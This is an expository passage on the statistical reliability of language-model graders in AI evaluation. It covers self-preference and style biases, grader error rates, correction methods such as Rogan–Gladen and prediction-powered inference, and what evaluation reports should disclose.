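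In reproductions of four earlier studies, covering 16 models and nine datasets, about half of the reported effects were no longer statistically significant once this control was added. On a reading-comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time, but it voted for other models' wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more often, so the 33.5% rate alone is not evidence that it favors its own answers.

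Some self-preference remained. On AlpacaEval, Qwen 2.5 32B voted for its own inferior responses 22.3% of the time, 11.9 points more than for the replacements. If its responses were inferior on half of the items, that excess would add about six points to its win rate. The excess was close to zero for Qwen models of up to 3 billion parameters and rose to 4.9 points at 7 billion and 9.2 at 14 billion. Three other language models decided by majority vote which responses were inferior, so these figures could include errors shared by those three. The Qwen models are also old, and the pattern may not extend to current models.

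Labels that identify the author may also bias a grader's scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had graders score selections instead of written prose, to keep writing style out of the comparison. When authorship was hidden, self-preference disappeared, and a small effect in the opposite direction remained after controls for quality and severity. When they labelled selections of matched quality as the grader's own or another's, scores rose for "self" and fell for "other", regardless of who had made them. An evaluator can prevent this labelling effect by removing model names from everything the grader sees, though a written response may still reveal its author through style.

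In the MMLU-Pro study, Gemma 4 31B rejected a quarter of Gemma 3's correct biology answers and almost none of Qwen's, even though the two Gemma models are from the same series.

### Length and formatting

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured graders' style preferences using pairs of responses with the same content, one formatted in markdown with headings and lists and the other written in plain prose. A grader without a preference should call each pair a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the grader chose the formatted version minus the share in which it chose the plain one. A second set of pairs tested length the same way, with one response expanded to about 2.8 times the length of the other.

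| Grader | Preference for formatting | Preference for the longer response |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Preferring a formatted response would not be an error if the formatting made it easier to read, so two people judged 30 of the formatting pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, four of the five graders chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. Both the human check and the dataset are small. The length test had 50 pairs, so Claude's apparent preference for shorter responses amounts to a net difference of six pairs.

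The graders responded to more than length. When Soumik cut responses off partway, all five graders picked the complete version in at least 88% of pairs. But three of them also favoured the longer responses in the expansion pairs, where the extra text added nothing of value. If two equally good models differ in how much they write, Llama 3.3 would therefore tend to favour the wordier one, while GPT-4o would be close to neutral.

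These scores are high partly because the paired responses were equally good, which left style as the only basis for choosing. The same preference should change fewer verdicts when one response is clearly better. The scores also come from pairwise grading, and a grader that marks each response separately has no second version to compare it with. The scores show that graders can treat models with different writing styles unequally, but they can't be converted into sensitivities and false-acceptance rates for a pass/fail evaluation.

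### More convincing mistakes

Stronger models tend to make mistakes that are harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model grade the solutions of all 15 without seeing the correct answers. When stronger models wrote the solutions, graders caught a much smaller share of the wrong ones (specificity) and accepted only a slightly larger share of the correct ones (sensitivity). Graders also accepted more of the correct solutions on easier problems, but their ability to catch wrong ones showed no consistent trend with difficulty.

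Both changes with solver strength favour the stronger model. Suppose model A truly passes 60% of items and model B 50%, and the grader accepts 90% of correct responses from both. If it also accepts 40% of A's wrong answers and 30% of B's, the graded pass rates are 70% and 60%, so the graded gap is ten points, the same as the true gap. Equal false-acceptance rates of 30% would have shrunk the gap to six points, but here A's higher rate happens to make up the difference.

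A grader may rank models in the wrong order when one is more convincing than its accuracy would suggest. In the previous section's example, such a model led by three points despite being ten points worse. Fluent writing or training against a similar grader might produce this mismatch, and averages over 15 models would not reveal it.

How often a model catches a mistake can depend on the mistake's source, even when no comparison of model strength is involved. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well language models detect false entries in reference lists. Two of the models caught 87% to 94% of the false entries made by altering real ones, but 72% to 73% of those written by GPT-5.1. The sample written by GPT-5.1 was small, at 90 entries. GPT-5.1 also had the most trouble detecting the entries it had written.

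### Rankings that come out right anyway

Many graders still rank models well. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed graders two models' solutions to the same mathematics problem and asked which were correct. On problems where exactly one solution was right, some graders identified it nearly every time when it came from the model that was better overall, but accuracy was often below 20% when it came from the weaker model. The graders had apparently learned to recognise how good models write, and Stephan and colleagues could predict 70% to 75% of the verdicts from word choice or grammatical patterns alone.

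This bias did not make the graders worse at ranking models. Every large grader chose the better model's solutions more often across the pairs of models tested, and the graders with 7 to 9 billion parameters did so for more than 90% of pairs. Stephan and colleagues recommend using graders for such aggregate comparisons rather than for single verdicts. They also note that a bias towards the more competent model helps to produce the correct ranking in this test. The result is therefore weaker evidence for comparisons in which the usual signs of competence are misleading, such as when a new model writes well but inaccurately and the other is terse but accurate.

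The translation data also look better when judged by how systems rank. In the scores published by von Däniken and colleagues, XCOMET put 95 of the 105 pairs of systems in the same order as the experts did. The systems in each of the ten reversed pairs were within 1.2 points of each other, while the best and worst systems were 4.5 points apart. Han and Kim's graders ranged from close agreement with the human ranking to almost none, so accurate ranking on one set of systems does not guarantee it on another.

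### A biased metric against a few human ratings

Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, argue that replacing a distrusted grader with a small number of human ratings can make a comparison between two systems worse. They treat human ratings as unbiased but highly variable, and automatic metrics as biased but stable. A stable metric with a small bias can be less likely than a few human ratings to put the two systems in the wrong order.

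Suppose model A truly passes 50% of items and model B 47%. With perfect human labels on 100 separate items per model, the standard error of the difference is about seven points, so the labels rank the models in the wrong order about a third of the time. The running example's grader, with the same error rates for both models, would shrink the three-point gap to 1.8. If it also accepts one percentage point fewer of A's responses, among both the correct and the incorrect ones, the graded gap is 0.8 points. On 20,000 items per model, the standard error is about half a point and the grader gets the order wrong only about 5% of the time, so the evaluator should prefer it to the 100 human labels per model.

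If the grader accepts three points fewer of A's responses, the graded gap becomes −1.2, and the same 20,000 items give the wrong order 99% of the time. The human labels are then the better choice, even though a third of them are wrong, so the choice depends on the size of the bias.

Wei and Jia estimated the size of the bias from four years of translation competitions, with 1,324 pairs of systems. With unlimited test items, the best metric, BERTScore, would still have put 8.6% of the pairs in the wrong order. Human raters needed about 600 judgments per system to do equally well. In a smaller dataset of 17 summarisation systems, the metrics had much larger biases and would have put between 29% and 38% of the pairs in the wrong order, however much test data was used. So the argument depends on the metric having a low bias, as the translation metrics did.

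Human ratings are also poor at detecting small differences. Wei and Jia calculate that detecting a one-point difference on a 100-point scale would take at least 10,000 judgments, even from an annotator who scored every translation correctly. BERTScore found significant differences in more than half of the pairs where the human ratings did not. As the MMLU-Pro results show, a significant difference in metric scores is evidence of a real difference in quality only if the metric's bias is smaller than the gap. Wei and Jia's analysis also treats the average rating of crowdworkers and researchers as the truth, and it predates language-model graders.

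### How large a gap has to be

The decomposition of the graded gap gives a test of whether unequal error rates could explain a lead. Their effect on the gap is an average of the models' differences in sensitivity and false-acceptance rate, weighted by the shares of correct and incorrect responses, so it cannot exceed the larger difference. If neither rate differs between the models by more than D points, and the grader's average J is positive, a model with a graded lead of more than D points must be truly better. To allow for sampling uncertainty, the whole confidence interval for the graded gap should lie beyond D.

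The table applies this to all eight of Fiedler's comparisons, including the law results from the previous section. Gaps are again Gemma 3 minus Qwen, in points.

| Subject | Grader | True gap | Graded gap | Larger difference in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | 24.2 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | 22.9 |
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | 6.0 |
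| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | 4.1 |
| Law | Mistral Large | +2.6 | +2.5 | 6.2 |
| Law | Gemma 4 31B | +2.6 | −4.0 | 8.2 |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 | 15.9 |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | +1.2 | +1.2 | 3.8 |

No graded gap exceeds the difference in error rates beside it, so the test would not have identified a winner in any of the eight comparisons. The graders' scores gave the wrong order in five of them and the correct order in the other three.

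An evaluator without labels has to guess D. In this study, D ranged from about 4 to 24 points for two models of similar accuracy. A lead of two or three points, common between neighbours on a leaderboard, is smaller than the lowest of these values, while a lead of 25 points would remain even at the highest. Whether grader error could explain a lead in between depends on the task and the grader. These estimates are rough because some come from fewer than a hundred wrong answers, and D could be larger for models with very different styles.

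The evaluator can narrow the range by considering which errors matter at the models' level of accuracy. When both models truly pass about 90% of items, a 20-point difference in false acceptance moves the graded gap by only two points, but a five-point difference in sensitivity moves it by 4.5. When both pass about 20%, the same difference in false acceptance moves the gap by 16 points, and the same difference in sensitivity moves it by one. A modest lead on a hard benchmark is therefore doubtful mainly because one model's wrong answers may be more convincing to the grader. On an easy benchmark, the main reason for doubt is that the grader may reject more of one model's correct answers.

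## Using human labels to correct the score and widen the interval

An evaluator can use a calibration set of human-labelled responses to estimate the grader's error rates and correct the score for them. The set is finite, so the estimated error rates are uncertain, and the interval has to include that uncertainty as well as the sampling uncertainty from the test items.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

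Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the classic correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It solves p = J·θ + f for θ and replaces each quantity with its estimate:

θ̂ = (p̂ − f̂) / (q̂1 − f̂).

Here p̂ is the score on the test, q̂1 is the share of correct calibration responses that the grader passed, and f̂ is the share of incorrect ones that it passed. In the running example, the formula gives (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 0.5, which is the true pass rate.

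Lee and colleagues apply this correction to model graders. For a calibration set with m1 correct and m0 incorrect responses, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

Var(θ̂) = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·f(1 − f)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / J².

The first term is the sampling uncertainty of the raw score, and the other two come from estimating f and q1. Dividing by J² enlarges all three, because a one-point error in the graded rate becomes an error of 1/J points in the corrected rate. The table gives the terms for a test of 1,000 items and a calibration set with 100 responses of each kind.

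| Source of uncertainty | Term in the sum | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | 0.000240 | 24% |
| Estimate of the false-acceptance rate | 0.000525 | 53% |
| Estimate of sensitivity | 0.000225 | 23% |

The sum is 0.00099. Dividing it by 0.36 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 5.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%. The uncorrected interval of 57% to 63% was less than a third as wide and excluded the true rate. Adding test items would hardly narrow the corrected interval. Even with an unlimited number, it would extend 8.9 points to either side instead of 10.3.

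For small calibration sets, Lee and colleagues adjust the formula by adding one pass and one fail to each group of labelled responses. This pulls extreme scores towards the middle, much as the Wilson interval does. In their simulations with this grader and these sample sizes, the adjusted interval covered the true pass rate close to 95% of the time at every rate they tried. They also used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate the win rates of six models among Chatbot Arena voters, with a tenth of the votes as the calibration set. The intervals covered the human win rate in 95% to 99% of random splits but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average.

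The bootstrap can also account for uncertainty in the correction. In each repetition, the evaluator resamples the labelled responses as well as the test items, recalculates q1 and f, and corrects the resampled score with the new rates. Fiedler computes his intervals this way. Resampling only the test items would treat the estimated error rates as exact.

### Human labels on their own

If the 200 labelled responses are a random sample of the model's responses, the evaluator could report the share that the humans passed. At a true pass rate of 50%, that estimate has a 95% interval of about ±7 points. The corrected score used the same 200 labels and another 1,000 marks from the grader, yet its interval was wider, at ±10 points. The Rogan–Gladen formula uses the labels only to estimate the grader's error rates, even though they also give a direct estimate of the model's pass rate.

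Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction gives the smaller variance, assuming unlimited grader marks. If sensitivity equals specificity, both must be above about 85% for the correction to give the smaller variance for any model. When both are 90%, it does so for models with true pass rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than the weaker ones. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini met it, so whether the correction gives the smaller variance depends on the task as well as the grader.

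### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the human labels to estimate the grader's average bias directly, without estimating q1 and f. For a pass rate, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of responses and have humans label them. Suppose that the humans pass 104 out of 200, or 52%.
2. Run the grader on the same 200 responses. Suppose that it passes 124, or 62%. Its estimated bias is then +10 points.
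3. Run the grader on the other 1,000 responses. Suppose that it passes 60%.
4. Subtract the estimated bias from this score, which gives 50%.

The same steps work for scores on a numeric scale, with averages in place of pass rates. The Rogan–Gladen approach needs more information for these scores, because the evaluator must estimate how often items with each true grade receive each possible grade. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues with six grades and 200 labelled items, the grader overused the middle grades and assigned one grade to 312 of 1,000 items when the true count was 250. The corrected count was 265.

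A weak grader can make PPI less precise than the human labels alone, because the grader's random mistakes enter the estimated bias. A refinement called PPI++ prevents this by giving the grader's marks an adjustable weight λ:

θ̂ = h + λ·(p̂_test − p̂_cal),

where h is the share of calibration responses that the humans passed, p̂_cal is the share of the same responses that the grader passed, and p̂_test is the grader's score on the remaining responses. In the example, the grader passed 62% of the labelled responses but only 60% of the others. This suggests that the labelled sample happened to contain slightly too many good responses, so the estimate should be a little lower than 52%. λ determines how much lower.

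Chen and colleagues give the value of λ that minimises the variance. It is equivalent to

λ = J·θ(1 − θ) / [ p(1 − p)·(1 + m/n) ],

where m is the number of labelled responses. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the quantities in it. With the values of the running example, λ is 0.52, and the estimate is 52% − 0.52 × 2, or about 51%. If the grader's marks carry no information, J and λ are both zero and the formula returns the human average.

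Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI. Fiedler shows that setting it to 1/J gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, so all four options are versions of one formula. The table compares their precision given 200 randomly chosen human labels and 1,000 further grader marks.

| λ | Method | 95% interval at a true pass rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human labels alone | ±6.9 points |
| 0.52 | PPI++ | ±5.7 |
| 1 | PPI | ±6.8 |
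| 1.67 | Rogan–Gladen | ±10.3 |

Rogan–Gladen does worst here because it adjusts too much for the difference between the two graded rates, which is mostly due to chance. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen, and that with pass-or-fail marks PPI++ has the lowest variance possible for a method of this kind. Their proofs assume that humans label a random sample of the responses.

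Researchers who use language models to label texts for statistical analysis face a similar choice. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) tested PPI and a related method on four datasets of short texts. On average, both methods gave estimates closer to those from a full set of expert labels than a small number of expert labels gave alone.

### Matching the calibration set to the test

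PPI and PPI++ need the grader's average bias to be the same on the calibration set as on the test. That bias depends on the share of correct responses, so it differs between the two sets if their shares differ. The Rogan–Gladen correction needs only q1 and f to match. The next table shows each method's average estimate when the running example's grader marks a model with a true pass rate of 50%, using calibration sets with different shares of correct responses.

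| Correct responses in the calibration set | PPI | PPI++ | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | about 31% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 60% | about 68% | 50% |

PPI++ is further off than PPI because it relies more on the human average, which comes from the wrong population. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern for PPI and Rogan–Gladen in simulations that varied the calibration set over this range. They argue that such mismatches are common, since teams often label a calibration set once and then use it for many tests. Some teams also give it equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses to estimate both error rates well. The Rogan–Gladen correction can use such a set without adjustment.

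The correction fails if the calibration responses are harder to grade than the test responses. Suppose a team built its calibration set from cases that caused trouble before, and the grader accepts 50% of the incorrect responses in it instead of the usual 30%. The corrected score is then (0.6 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5), or 25%, which is half the true rate. Differences in length, style or type of question could have similar effects. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long responses, correcting within each group and combining the results. This requires enough labels in every group.

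An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by labelling a random subset of the responses being tested. All the methods are then valid, and PPI++ is the most precise.

### How many labels a grader can save

The precision of PPI++ depends on ρ, the correlation between the grader's marks and the human labels across a model's responses. With unlimited grader marks, PPI++ multiplies the variance of the human average by 1 − ρ², which is equivalent to having 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many human labels. In the running example, ρ² is 0.375 and the factor is 1.6, so 200 labels give the same precision as 320 would without a grader. An interval of ±3 points would require about 1,070 human labels without a grader, about 670 with PPI++, and about 1,780 with the Rogan–Gladen correction.

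Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased way of combining the two kinds of marks can save more human labels than this correlation allows. They also prove that when the grader is no more accurate at the task than the model it evaluates, the factor cannot exceed two, so the grader can save at most half of the human labels, however many responses it marks.

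For example, suppose a grader without an answer key marks true-or-false questions by answering each one itself and passing the responses that match. It is right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the model's. If the model is also right 90% of the time, each human label is worth only 1.6 labels used without the grader. If the model is right half the time, each label is worth 2.8. The grader is wrong equally often in both cases, but the better model makes so few mistakes that they are hard to distinguish from the grader's.

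In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that model graders reduced the number of labels needed by more than a factor of two only when leading models judged much weaker ones. This is discouraging for evaluating new models, which may well be better than any available grader. Because comparing answers is often easier than producing them, a grader with a reference answer can be more accurate than the model it grades, in which case the factor-of-two limit does not apply. Saving a third or half of the experts' time can also be valuable when each label takes a physician an hour.

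### Error rates borrowed from another model

PPI++ needs human labels for every model in a comparison. The Rogan–Gladen correction can instead reuse estimates of q1 and f from one model's responses for all the others, which Fiedler calls shared calibration. This is valid only if the grader's error rates are the same for every model.

Suppose that the evaluator corrects model A's score with error rates estimated on model B. With Δ again meaning A − B, Fiedler's formula for the resulting bias is equivalent to

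bias = [ θ_A·Δq1 + (1 − θ_A)·Δf ] / J_B.

The numerator is the error that unequal rates add to A's raw score. The correction divides this error by J, so it magnifies the error more when the grader is weaker. A two-point difference in both error rates biases the corrected score by 3.3 points when J is 0.6 and by 10 points when J is 0.2.

Shared calibration also cannot reverse a wrong ranking. Both corrected scores subtract the same f and divide by the same J, so the corrected gap is simply

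(p_A − p_B) / J.

In the earlier example, the false-acceptance rates are 0.30 for A and 0.45 for B, and B leads by three points in the raw scores although A is ten points better. Correcting both scores with A's error rates increases B's lead to five points.

In Fiedler's simulations, model B was truly five points better than A, and the grader's J was 0.3 for A. When its J was 0.6 for B, shared calibration gave a larger bias and lower coverage than the uncorrected marks. PPI++ with labels for both models stayed comparatively stable.

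### Corrected estimates on MMLU-Pro

Fiedler then tried the corrections on the MMLU-Pro comparisons, where the uncorrected marks had often put the wrong model ahead. He used a random third of the questions as the calibration set. For shared calibration, he estimated the error rates on Qwen 2.5 and used them for Gemma 3 as well, as a team might do when it has a new model but no budget for new labels. The table gives Gemma 3's lead in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

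| Subject and grader | True gap | Rogan–Gladen, shared | Rogan–Gladen, per model | PPI++, per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) |
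| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) | −0.4 (−4.4 to +3.7) |
| Law, Mistral Large | +2.6 | +12.6 (−7.1 to +37.4) | −13.0 (−45.7 to +24.5) | +1.1 (−4.5 to +6.8) |
| Law, Gemma 4 31B | +2.6 | −8.1 (−17.7 to +1.1) | −5.6 (−24.5 to +12.9) | +0.9 (−4.5 to +6.4) |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | +1.2 | +20.8 (+12.2 to +31.9) | −7.3 (−29.1 to +12.2) | +4.7 (−1.0 to +10.2) |
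| Engineering, Gemma 4 31B | +1.2 | +2.9 (−4.6 to +10.8) | +2.3 (−11.8 to +17.4) | +5.4 (−0.1 to +11.0) |

Shared calibration put Qwen ahead by 22 to 33 points in biology, with intervals far from zero, when Gemma 3 was actually ahead by almost five. Dividing by J made the graders' misleading gaps about 2 to 2.5 times as large. The shared intervals missed the true gap in six of the eight comparisons, the same six that the uncorrected intervals missed.

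The mathematics results show that checks on shared calibration can miss errors. Fiedler's diagnostic flagged no problem, because the intervals for ΔJ included zero for both graders. Shared calibration still produced confident leads for Qwen when the models were practically equal. With Mistral Large, small differences in the estimated error rates lowered Gemma 3's corrected score by about five points, which was most of its total error of seven points.

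Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistakes, and all eight intervals contained the true gap. But the widest spans 116 points, which is too wide to help in choosing a model. The intervals are wide because the J values are low. On the law questions, for example, Mistral Large's J for Gemma 3 was 0.14. The separate Rogan–Gladen correction estimated Gemma 3's accuracy at 1.9%, with an interval from 0% to 38%, while PPI++ estimated it at 37.0%, with an interval from 32% to 42%. The true accuracy was 33.4%.

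PPI++ gave by far the most useful intervals, but it missed the true gap in biology, where it exaggerated Gemma 3's lead by about nine points. Its intervals in the table used labels for both models on the whole calibration set, twice as many labels as shared calibration used. Fiedler also ran a version with the same number of labels as shared calibration, divided between the two models. This version gave wider intervals, and one of its two biology intervals also missed the true gap, so PPI++ missed in three of four biology intervals across both versions.

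All four attempts used the same random third of the questions, so their failures were not independent. When J is low, PPI++ stays close to the pass rates in the calibration set. Fiedler's figures imply that Gemma 3 led by about 13 points in that set, compared with 4.8 on the test questions. A split this uneven should be uncommon with around 240 calibration questions, but it can happen by chance. Testing whether the PPI++ intervals miss more often than they should would require many random splits.

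### Disputed human labels

All of these corrections treat the human label as the truth. If the labellers share a bias, the corrected score will be biased too, and the interval won't account for it. Suppose a panel of physicians is slightly lenient, passing 95% of correct responses and 10% of incorrect ones. With enough of the panel's labels, PPI would put the running example's model at 52.5% instead of 50%, and the interval would narrow around 52.5%.

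Random labelling mistakes do less harm to PPI, which then estimates the share of responses that such labellers would pass. They can do more harm to the Rogan–Gladen correction when the calibration set and the test have different shares of correct responses. Suppose labellers mislabel 10% of correct responses and 10% of incorrect ones, and half of the calibration responses are truly correct. Each labelled group then contains some responses that belong in the other, so the grader's apparent sensitivity falls from 90% to 84% and its apparent false-acceptance rate rises from 30% to 36%. If the tested model truly passes 80% of items, the correction gives 87.5%. Without the labelling mistakes, it would give 80%, even though the shares differ.

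Qualified experts often disagree, as the two physicians in the study by Hisada and colleagues did on almost a quarter of the criteria. *EuroExec* (2026), which has human experts evaluate models on business decisions, acknowledges that another batch of evaluators would produce different numbers, and that newer models become harder to add as the organisation loses access to the original experts. A later evaluator might have to choose between a new panel and shared calibration, both of which make the new score harder to compare with the old ones.

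If several experts label each response, the evaluator can measure how much the corrected score depends on the choice of expert. Adding more responses will not remove this uncertainty. Lee and colleagues suggest that where people disagree for good reasons, the target may have to be a distribution of human judgments instead of a single label. The evaluator could then report that a response would satisfy 70% of physicians, instead of calling it correct or incorrect.

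Whether a grader's preference counts as a bias can also depend on who the labellers are. Xu, Zeng and colleagues tried to remove a presumed preference for length from rankings of news summaries in the SummEval dataset. The human raters also tended to prefer longer summaries, so after the adjustment the rankings found 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%.

### New models and unfamiliar domains

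Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a check for teams that want to reuse a calibration on new systems. The team uses one system's responses to learn how to convert a grader's scores into reference scores. For each new system, it then collects a small sample of reference labels and tests whether the converted scores are right on average. If they are not, the team recalibrates or makes no claim about that system's absolute quality.

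Landesberg and Narayan tested this on almost 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with five versions of a system. The calibration carried over to a copy of the original, a stronger model and a version with a different prompt. It failed for a version designed to be unhelpful, and the check detected the failure. GPT-5 supplied the reference labels, so the experiment shows that one model's scores can predict another's but provides no evidence about human judgments. The unhelpful version was also an extreme case. With the running example's grader, an audit of 50 labels would detect a bias of 11 points only about half the time, so passing the check is weak evidence against a smaller bias.

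Moving from one domain to another causes similar problems. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied graders that give a probability that an answer is correct. They fitted a conversion to make these probabilities accurate in one domain, such as school mathematics, and applied it in another, such as summarisation or programming. Across eight domains, a standard conversion fitted in the original domain had a harm rate of 34%. Fitting a simpler conversion on 16 labels from the new domain reduced this to 9%.

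Most of the 13 graders were small open models, and the correct labels came from rules such as matching an answer or running a program's tests. Accurate probabilities are also a stricter requirement than an accurate average score. But Afrin and Shihab also prove that, whatever the grader, no method can guarantee accurate probabilities in a new domain using only labels from the old one and unlabelled responses from the new one, without assumptions about how the domains are related. This is because two domains can look identical in all the available data and still differ in which answers are correct.

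### Bounds from assumed error rates

An evaluator with no human labels can still calculate which true pass rates are compatible with a plausible range of grader errors. When p lies between f and q1, the corrected rate (p − f)/(q1 − f) falls as either q1 or f rises. The highest plausible values of q1 and f therefore give the lower end of the range of true pass rates, and their lowest plausible values give the upper end.

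Suppose that the graded pass rate is 60% and that the evaluator believes sensitivity lies between 0.85 and 0.95 and specificity between 0.6 and 0.8. The false-acceptance rate is then between 0.2 and 0.4, and the bounds are

- lowest: (0.60 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40) = 36%
- highest: (0.60 − 0.20)/(0.85 − 0.20) = 62%.

These bounds allow for grader error but not for sampling uncertainty. Replacing 60% with the ends of its Wilson interval for 1,000 items, 56.9% and 63.0%, widens the bounds to about 31% and 66%. Adding more items can't make the range narrower than 36% to 62%. The range also has no coverage rate of its own, because it depends on whether the assumed error rates are right. Evaluators who take those rates from another study have to argue that the graders, prompts and tasks are similar enough.

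The calculation can also start from the true pass rate that a decision requires. If the hospital requires at least 55% and the grader's sensitivity is 90%, a graded rate of 60% is sufficient only if the false-acceptance rate is at most 23%. If similar graders are known to accept 30% of wrong answers, the evidence is insufficient.

An agreement rate alone gives much looser bounds on the true pass rate. Dorner and colleagues show that if the grader agrees with the reference label on a share r of responses, its bias can be as large as 1 − r in either direction. With 80% agreement and a graded pass rate of 60%, the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. When two models are compared, their biases can point in opposite directions, so the graded scores are guaranteed to rank them correctly only if their true pass rates differ by more than 2(1 − r). Guaranteeing the right order for models that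 differ by less than two percentage points would require agreement above 99%.

### Small calibration sets

An evaluator with only a handful of labels can combine estimates with bounds. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes constrained maximum likelihood, which searches for the values of θ, q1 and f that make all the observed data most probable. These data include the labelled responses and the much larger number that have only a grader's mark. The constraints keep q1 and f within plausible ranges, so that a few odd labels cannot push the estimates to extreme values.

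Shen and colleagues derive these ranges from the human labels, so the method still needs some. They treat every error rate as equally likely, update on the labels and keep the central 75% of the resulting distribution. If the grader accepted 9 of 10 correct responses, the method constrains its sensitivity to between about 71% and 94%. If it accepted 90 of 100, the range is about 86% to 93%. The ranges narrow as labels accumulate. They could also come from outside knowledge, as in the bounds above, but the estimate would then depend on that knowledge being correct.

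The method accepts some bias in exchange for less variance. Each 75% range excludes the true error rate about a quarter of the time, and the estimate of θ then shifts to compensate. Shen and colleagues report that the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods, including PPI variants. A version that estimated separate error rates for responses on which the grader was more or less confident had a mean squared error up to about 30% lower than the strongest alternative's. Gains were largest when labels were scarce.

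Because mean squared error is in squared units, a 30% reduction makes the typical error about 16% smaller, and a 9% reduction makes it about 5% smaller. Even when an estimate is closer to θ on average, its interval can have the wrong coverage, because a bias of unknown size can shift the interval away from θ. With 20 labels, constrained likelihood may give the best single estimate, but the uncertainty around it will still be large.

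## What an evaluation report should disclose

The corrections in the previous section need information that only the evaluator has, such as how often the grader was wrong and who decided what counted as wrong. A reader who sees only a pass rate and an interval cannot apply any of them. Fiedler ends his study with a checklist of seven things for evaluators to do:

1. State what the score estimates and whether it is corrected, and if so, how.
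2. Separate claims about one model from comparisons between models.
3. Describe the calibration set, including its size and whether the compared models share it.
4. Give confidence intervals and state which kinds of randomness they cover.
5. Report the grader's sensitivity (q1), specificity (q0) and J, with intervals.
6. For comparisons, also report the difference in J between the models, with an interval.
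7. Make a weaker claim when these figures indicate trouble.

The list leaves out the grader's identity, its prompt and any relation between the grader and the tested model, which a reader also needs.

### What the score estimates and what the interval covers

Depending on what the evaluator means, a score of 60% on 1,000 questions can be an estimate of four different quantities:

| | On these 1,000 questions | On all questions of this kind |
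|---|---|---|
| Responses the grader passes | the observed score | p |
| Responses that are truly correct | the result of labelling all 1,000 | θ |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes two kinds of accuracy in *New Report*, the February 2026 announcement of its publication on statistical models for evaluation. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on the wider population of questions. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it also includes uncertainty from the choice of questions. When NIST analysed 22 models on three benchmarks, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

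The announcement does not discuss the difference between the rows. It defines accuracy as the share of correct outputs and divides the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. If a model grader marked the outputs and accepted a wrong answer every time, the question would look easy. Grading mistakes on only some runs would make the tested model look inconsistent. Grader leniency that affected all questions equally would not show up in either part of the variation.

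The report should also give the number of questions, the number of responses per question and the number of times the grader marked each response, because evaluators can mistake repeated marks for extra data. If an evaluator runs the grader ten times on the same 1,000 responses and treats the results as 10,000 independent marks, the interval extends about one percentage point to either side instead of three, although the test still has only 1,000 questions.

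Fiedler follows his own checklist when he describes his intervals. He says they cover the random split of questions into calibration and test sets, the limited size of the calibration set and, where he used them, repeated grader runs. He adds that applying the results to other questions means assuming that the test questions represent them. Two such sentences are enough to prevent most misreadings.

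### The grader, its instructions and its relation to the tested model

Error rates depend on the grader and its prompt, so a reader who knows neither cannot tell whether published error rates apply. In the previous example, a grader update made a true improvement of ten points look like a decline of eight. A reader told only that answers were "graded by a language model" could not detect this. Naming the model family may not be enough either, since providers update models and sometimes serve the same model with different settings.

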